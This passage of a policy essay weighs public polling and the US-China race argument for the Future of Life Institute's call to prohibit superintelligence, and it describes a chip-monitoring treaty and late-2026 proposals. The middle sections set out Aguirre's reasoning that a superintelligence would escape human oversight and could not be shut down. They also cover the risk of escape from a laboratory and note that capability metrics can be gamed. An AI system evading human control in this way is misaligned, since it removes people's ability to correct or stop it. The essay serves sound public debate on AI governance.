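FLI called for more studies by independent researchers. Most later surveys ask about AI in general. They show that the public is as wary as FLI suggested, but provide less evidence about whether it wants a prohibition.

Gallup's 2025 survey is a useful check on FLI's polling because Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has nearly the opposite interest. It is a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology. Gallup asked respondents to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But 79% of respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

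Public concern had not eased by autumn 2026. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

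Readers could easily confuse this third figure, 64%, with FLI's, but a person can think AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence eventually.

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), so loss of control, which is central to the case for prohibition, is not the main fear for most of the public.

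Wording can change such results a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of random samples and excluded polls of online volunteers, which can be badly wrong. One volunteer poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample. In all five surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's survey, 52% were negative, 9% were positive, and 37% chose the middle option. None of the five headline questions was about superintelligence.

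### Polls that ask about stopping

A few polls in 2026 asked about policies closer to the Statement's demand. In September the progressive pollster Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan by Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The question combined two policies, so voters who wanted only the temporary pause could not say so.

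Late that month, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The drop from 64% a year earlier does not show that opposition fell, because the firm had changed both the question and the group it sampled.

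The most informative test came from the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It compared different alternatives with the same ban, which would have stopped any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute used an opt-in panel, the kind that Roser excludes, but the 42-point fall in support for the ban is too large for that alone to explain.

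| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, October 2025 | Positions on developing superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 16% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | For or against a pause plus a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% for, 25% against |
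| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

When polls offer an option between a halt and unrestricted development, most respondents choose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise concluded in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is awkward for Sanders and Casar, whose bill starts with a halt, but less so for the Statement, which would not restrict ordinary AI. None of the polls in the table offers a choice between safety standards and a ban limited to superintelligence.

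In its closest question, the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the true figure is probably lower. The answer need not conflict with the 66% who preferred standards to a ban, because those standards included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, and a voter who assumed the guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban as well. Advocates would reply that most voters chose an option that does not exist, because nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence.

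### How much voters care

Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and AI has ranked low among the issues that decide votes. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

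Taken literally, those answers are very strange. Many respondents probably did not really expect AI to kill their children, or thought politicians could do nothing about it. A politician who ignored these respondents would have risked few votes that summer. The survey predates the September warnings from AI company staff and the introduction of the American bill, so the 6% may be out of date.

Voters have reacted more strongly to data centres. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026) reported that midterm candidates of both parties had been quicker than the Democrats' 2028 presidential hopefuls to embrace ideas such as a pause on data centres. It cited a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A campaign against data centres might slow superintelligence as a side effect, but objecting to a data centre over noise or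 electricity bills does not show what a person thinks about superintelligence.

### What would count as public buy-in

The polls are good evidence that the Statement's second condition is not met today. Only FLI's poll offered a range of positions on superintelligence itself, and 16% of its respondents were in favour. No plausible correction for the sponsor or the wording would turn that into strong support.

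The polls are much weaker evidence about what the public would accept later. Suppose scientists confirmed that superintelligence could be built safely, and everyone in FLI's poll who had asked for that confirmation came to favour building it. Adding their 34% to the 16% already in favour gives 50%, with 30% still opposed and the rest undecided. The Statement sets no threshold for strong buy-in, so it is unclear whether 50% would be enough.

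Some of the 34% might also reject the confirmation. In the same poll, one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so assurances from the companies would probably not be enough.

A binding vote would show public consent more clearly than a poll. In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to open a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted against, and the plant never opened. Those voters had months of public argument to draw on, far more than the few paragraphs given to FLI's respondents. Pollsters can narrow that gap by presenting arguments from both sides before asking people what they want. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation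 may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals it tested for regulating AI.

Even an American referendum would leave out most of the people at risk, and opinion elsewhere differs. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Ipsos's 32-country survey for 2026 likewise found more nervousness in Europe and North America, and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. These surveys concern today's AI, so they cannot show whether Indians or Brazilians would consent to superintelligence, but FLI cannot assume that the rest of the world shares American doubts.

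A lack of public consent also does not justify a prohibition by itself. Companies do not normally need a majority's permission to develop a product, and the usual reason to require it would be that the product endangers people who never chose to use it. The argument from consent therefore depends on the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence. Someone who rejects that claim can accept the results of FLI's poll and still oppose the ban.

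## The claim that rivals must race, and the replies to it

A person can believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and still oppose a ban because they think a rival would build one anyway. In American politics the rival is nearly always China. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported.

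Trump may not have meant superintelligence in the Statement's sense. He also said he would now use the word for all AI, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He may have meant only that the country with the best AI comes out ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his adviser David Sacks defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That goal is about market share, so a ban on superintelligence would barely affect it.

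Others mean the race literally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's "very survival" depended on it. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Senators from both parties also use the framing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying "we want to win against China".

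The most careful version of the argument is that the first country to have a superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could close, because a superintelligence could do research, plan military operations and break into computers faster than any human opponent. People who make this argument conclude that, because Chinese companies are not far behind American ones, an American ban would only let the Chinese Communist Party have superintelligence first, not prevent it from being built.

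Some advocates of a halt accept much of this argument. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at MIRI, whose leaders think superintelligence would kill everyone, so they have no motive to understate what a pause would achieve. But catching up is easier than leading, and a company that matched today's best models in six months might still need years to reach superintelligence.

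### Whether anyone could win

Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who signed the Statement, wrote that neither side "wins" by building something far smarter than itself that it cannot control. Mowshowitz reproduces the comment.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who now heads FLI, develops this point in *Control Inversion* (2025). He defines meaningful control of a system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people could not have this control over a superintelligence, for three reasons.

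- Control is a contest, and people would be up against an opponent that was faster and better at strategy. Whatever limits they started with, they would eventually lose.
- Even a superintelligence that shared their aims would think too fast, and in too much depth, for them to supervise it.
- Companies in a race have commercial reasons to delegate decisions to AI and to neglect controls that might have worked.

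Aguirre illustrates the second reason with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass for her staff. They mean well but cannot wait for her, so they find ways to make decisions without her, until she runs the company in name only. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the argument "quite persuasive" in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*).

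If Aguirre is right, the winner of the race will only be the first to release an uncontrollable power into the world. He allows that engineers might build a controllable superintelligence by carefully extending formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically. But this would take extreme care and require companies to reverse most of their present priorities, and racing discourages both.

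A government could accept the analogy and still have a reason to race. The chief executive has lost control, but her company may still be making the products she wanted. A government that trusted its engineers to give a superintelligence the right aims might accept a similar loss of control, and would certainly prefer American aims to Chinese ones. To remove the motive for racing, advocates must also argue that nobody can reliably give a superintelligence the aims they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim, and MacAskill's objections to it apply here too.

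The argument that nobody can win the race also leaves open what a country should do if its rival refuses to stop. It is a good reason for both countries to stop, but a much weaker reason for one to stop alone, because a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in San Francisco.

### What controllable tools could deliver

Stopping would mean giving up less if ordinary AI could provide most of what people want from superintelligence. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. Today's systems may be highly capable but narrow, general but dependent on human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins,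 shows how much a narrow tool can do. It cannot plan or act on its own, but two of its makers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

General models can do a wider range of work than any single narrow tool, from animation to data analysis, which weakens the case for relying on narrow tools alone. But a ban that used the Statement's definition would leave today's general models legal.

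The claim about tools is also about benefits, while the claim that rivals must race is about relative power. A general who expected China to build a superintelligence would not be much reassured by an American program that cured cancer. Good tools make it more attractive for rivals to halt together, but they don't make it safer for one side to halt alone.

### Whether China is in the same race

Chinese policy documents suggest priorities other than a race to superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state project would require.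 This last point is the best evidence, because a government can leave an ambition out of a public plan more easily than it can hide a huge concentration of chips.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The Chinese companies' budgets are much smaller than their American rivals'. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

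Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who examined the rhetoric of the AI race in a 2025 paper, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", dangerous partly because it could come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" and warns the United States against provoking it. The idea of a race has also helped people seek money. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

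Beijing could quickly decide to race if American companies seemed close to success. The evidence justifies trying to negotiate with China before it commits itself to a race, but it does not show that Chinese companies would stop if American ones did.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race could start a war before anybody built a superintelligence. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its strength and expect to win. A country that feared falling permanently behind might also strike first. Some strategists worry that a superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect the submarines even then. If he is right, coming second would not be fatal, and racing would be much less urgent.

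### Two countries deciding whether to stop

A simple example shows how these arguments interact. Each country either stops or builds. Higher numbers are better, and the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance *q* that superintelligence escapes control and leaves both countries with 0. If B stops, A can expect 4(1 − *q*) from building and 3 from stopping, so building is better only if *q* is below 25%. If B builds, A faces the danger either way. A can expect 2(1 − *q*) from building and 1 − *q* from stopping, so building is better at any *q* below 100%.

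When *q* is below 25%, each country builds whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties to hold. When *q* is above 25%, each country prefers to stop if the other stops and to build if the other builds. Country A should stop only if it thinks the chance that B will stop is more than (1 − *q*)/3*q*. This threshold is 78% when *q* is 30%, 50% when *q* is 40%, and 22% when *q* is 60%. The more dangerous superintelligence is, the less a country needs to trust the other before stopping, and inspections can provide that trust.

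The 25% threshold depends on the payoffs. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments halt, but in this example both countries would still build at 10%, because extinction scores only one point below losing the race. If an escape scored −16 for each country instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 5%. Better tools would also lower it. If they raised the value of a joint halt from 3 to 3.6 for each country, the threshold would be 10%.

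The two governments may also disagree about *q*. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A president who puts *q* near zero would want to build even if he could monitor every chip in China. Verification becomes the deciding issue only once both governments take the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025.

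Harris thinks such agreement is possible. He points out that Xi Jinping personally asked President Biden for an understanding that would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. But that promise required little of either country and included no inspections, so it is weak evidence that either would let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

### How an agreement would check on a halt

Chips are much easier to count than AI capabilities. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a highly concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on this.

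The United States and China would lead a coalition and start as the only members of its executive council. Nobody in the coalition could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the coalition's limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

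The coalition would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, monitor electricity use and listen to whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors in those buildings would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, in person at first and later perhaps through tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

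The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording could cover sabotage or an air strike like Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and had agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, which could take decades.

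Secret projects are the agreement's obvious weakness. Scher and colleagues think large hidden facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but that governments might build them later. They admit they can't predict how well their measures would work. A leader who suspected a hidden project might leave the agreement and try to build superintelligence first, as country A does in the example when it stops trusting B.

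Better algorithms would undermine the limits even if everyone obeyed them. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need approval. If the yearly gain were sixfold, the same drop would take about two and a half years. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2.

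The agreement would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But the estimate covers only people, and AI now does a growing share of the research at Anthropic. The drafters say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that these more intrusive controls may soon be necessary, if they aren't already.

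Dean Ball's fear of a global authority with unchecked power applies more to this plan than to either country's bill. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and propose to limit that risk through narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's argument that nobody would control it. Advocates cannot assume both outcomes at once, but they can argue that either would be worse than a regime of inspections.

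### What leaders proposed in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

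The text would not require anyone to stop at those thresholds, and it doesn't mention superintelligence. Its sponsors were trying to build a coalition without the leading AI power. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that the sponsors found Washington reluctant to address the risks, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted a global "technology stability" body. A modest text was easier for many governments to sign, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

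The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing of AI", and within an hour Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). FLI thought the leaders' call was too weak. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre demanded licences only for companies that could guarantee control, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to shut companies that broke the rules out of their markets. Canada or Germany could do that without American consent, although a company might accept the loss of some customers to stay in the race.

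FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, called the leaders' proposals "excellent first steps" but opposed any law that would shield companies from liability (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). He urged governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future deal between China and the United States. Even FLI's demands that week were weaker than its own Statement, since a licence would not depend on scientific consensus or public support. However, a single country could begin acting on them at once.

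The companies' leaders want to slow down without stopping. On 12 September Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, Roytburg reports. Eleven days later Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Under his proposals, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

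Amodei opposes a general pause. He has long argued that democracies should stay ahead of China, and the length of the delay he proposes fits that aim. One such delay would use up a third to a half of a six-month American lead, whereas an open-ended pause would use up all of it. But a delay makes superintelligence safer only if evaluators can find the dangerous faults in that time and the government then acts on their findings. Under his plan, a company could still build superintelligence if it waited between steps and the government did not intervene.

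On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to the Statement. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their plan resembles the Statement's first condition, applied in stages. It lacks the second, public buy-in, and an agreement among laboratories would not bind one that refused to join. It would also let OpenAI keep building more capable systems as long as it could show adequate safeguards, which a prohibition would not.

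OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips without seeing a company's models, but to measure perplexity they would need access to the models, including any the company had not disclosed.
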